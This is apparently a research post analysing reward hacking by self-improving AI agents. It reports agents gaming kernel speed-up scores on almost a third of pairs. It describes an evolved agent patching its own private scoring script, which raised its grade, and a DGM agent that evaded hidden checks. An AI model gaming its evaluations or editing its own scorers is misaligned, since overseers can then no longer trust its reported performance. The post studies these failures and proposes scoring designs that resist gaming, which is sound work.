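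An agent could lower its hacking rate by failing to speed anything up, because a kernel that never gets past the 1.02 threshold can't count as hacking. Ruling this out would require knowing how many kernels passed the threshold and how much real speed-up each agent delivered. The rate can also include kernels that crash in training because the agent tuned them too closely to the test input, which is closer to overfitting than to cheating. It is best read as the share of pairs in which the visible score was badly misleading, whatever the reason.

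Srikanth and colleagues stress that the search never optimised for less reward hacking. That is true of the kernels, but the search did something closely related by keeping agents according to private scores, so an agent that tuned its solutions to the public score tended to lose. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that a private test will decide the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. This could plausibly reduce reward hacking, although Srikanth and colleagues did not test which changes were responsible. The final agent still reward-hacked on almost a third of the pairs.

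### A scoring script that the agent repaired

The same final agent contains a patch for one of the selection tasks. The task's private scoring script had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a solution failed one. The patch limits the effect to the case that failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The repair makes the grade more accurate, but it also raises the grade of any agent that has it without making that agent a better researcher. If the grade averages $T$ tasks scored from 0 to 1, the crash wiped out a share $f$ of the runs on this task, and those runs deserved an average score of $s$, the repair adds

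$$\frac{f\,s}{T}$$

With $T$ tasks, the repair can add at most $1/T$ to an agent's grade. AIDE²'s grade rose by 0.075 over the main run, so with 14 or more tasks the repair can't explain the whole rise, though it could explain a noticeable part. With 20 tasks, a crash in half of the runs and a deserved score of 0.7, it would add 0.0175, which is more than the average gain from an accepted rewrite (0.011). It would also account for over half of the final agent's 0.029-point lead over Weco's own agent on the selection tasks, if Weco's agent ran with the broken script. Regrading all the agents with the repaired script would show how much the repair contributed.

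This objection does not apply to the gains on the four external benchmarks, which do not use the script. Those gains are therefore better evidence of research ability than the grade is.

### Designs that limit gaming

Separating public and private scores, as AIDE² does, would have made MGM's Polyglot result easier to interpret, because MGM's agent may have been able to run the tests that decided its score. But the repair shows that this separation doesn't fully protect the score, since an agent whose code can fix a private scoring script could presumably also damage it. It would be safer to run the scorer from a separate copy that no agent can edit, and to have a person apply any repair for every agent at once.

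Hiding the scoring code from agents also helps. In DGM's side experiment, Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions because they had seen more gaming when agents could read them. The version that scored perfectly still evaded the check, so evaluators also need to examine what high-scoring agents do.

Testing on a different family of tasks can reveal tricks that depend on one scorer, provided the new scorer works differently. The kernel experiment is a good example because it measures the kernels in the training programs they are meant to speed up. DGM's transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is a weaker check against gaming because unit tests decide both scores, so a general trick for passing unit tests could work on both. The closest equivalent for coding agents would be to use METR's method and have maintainers review patches from the base and evolved agents without knowing which agent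 wrote them.
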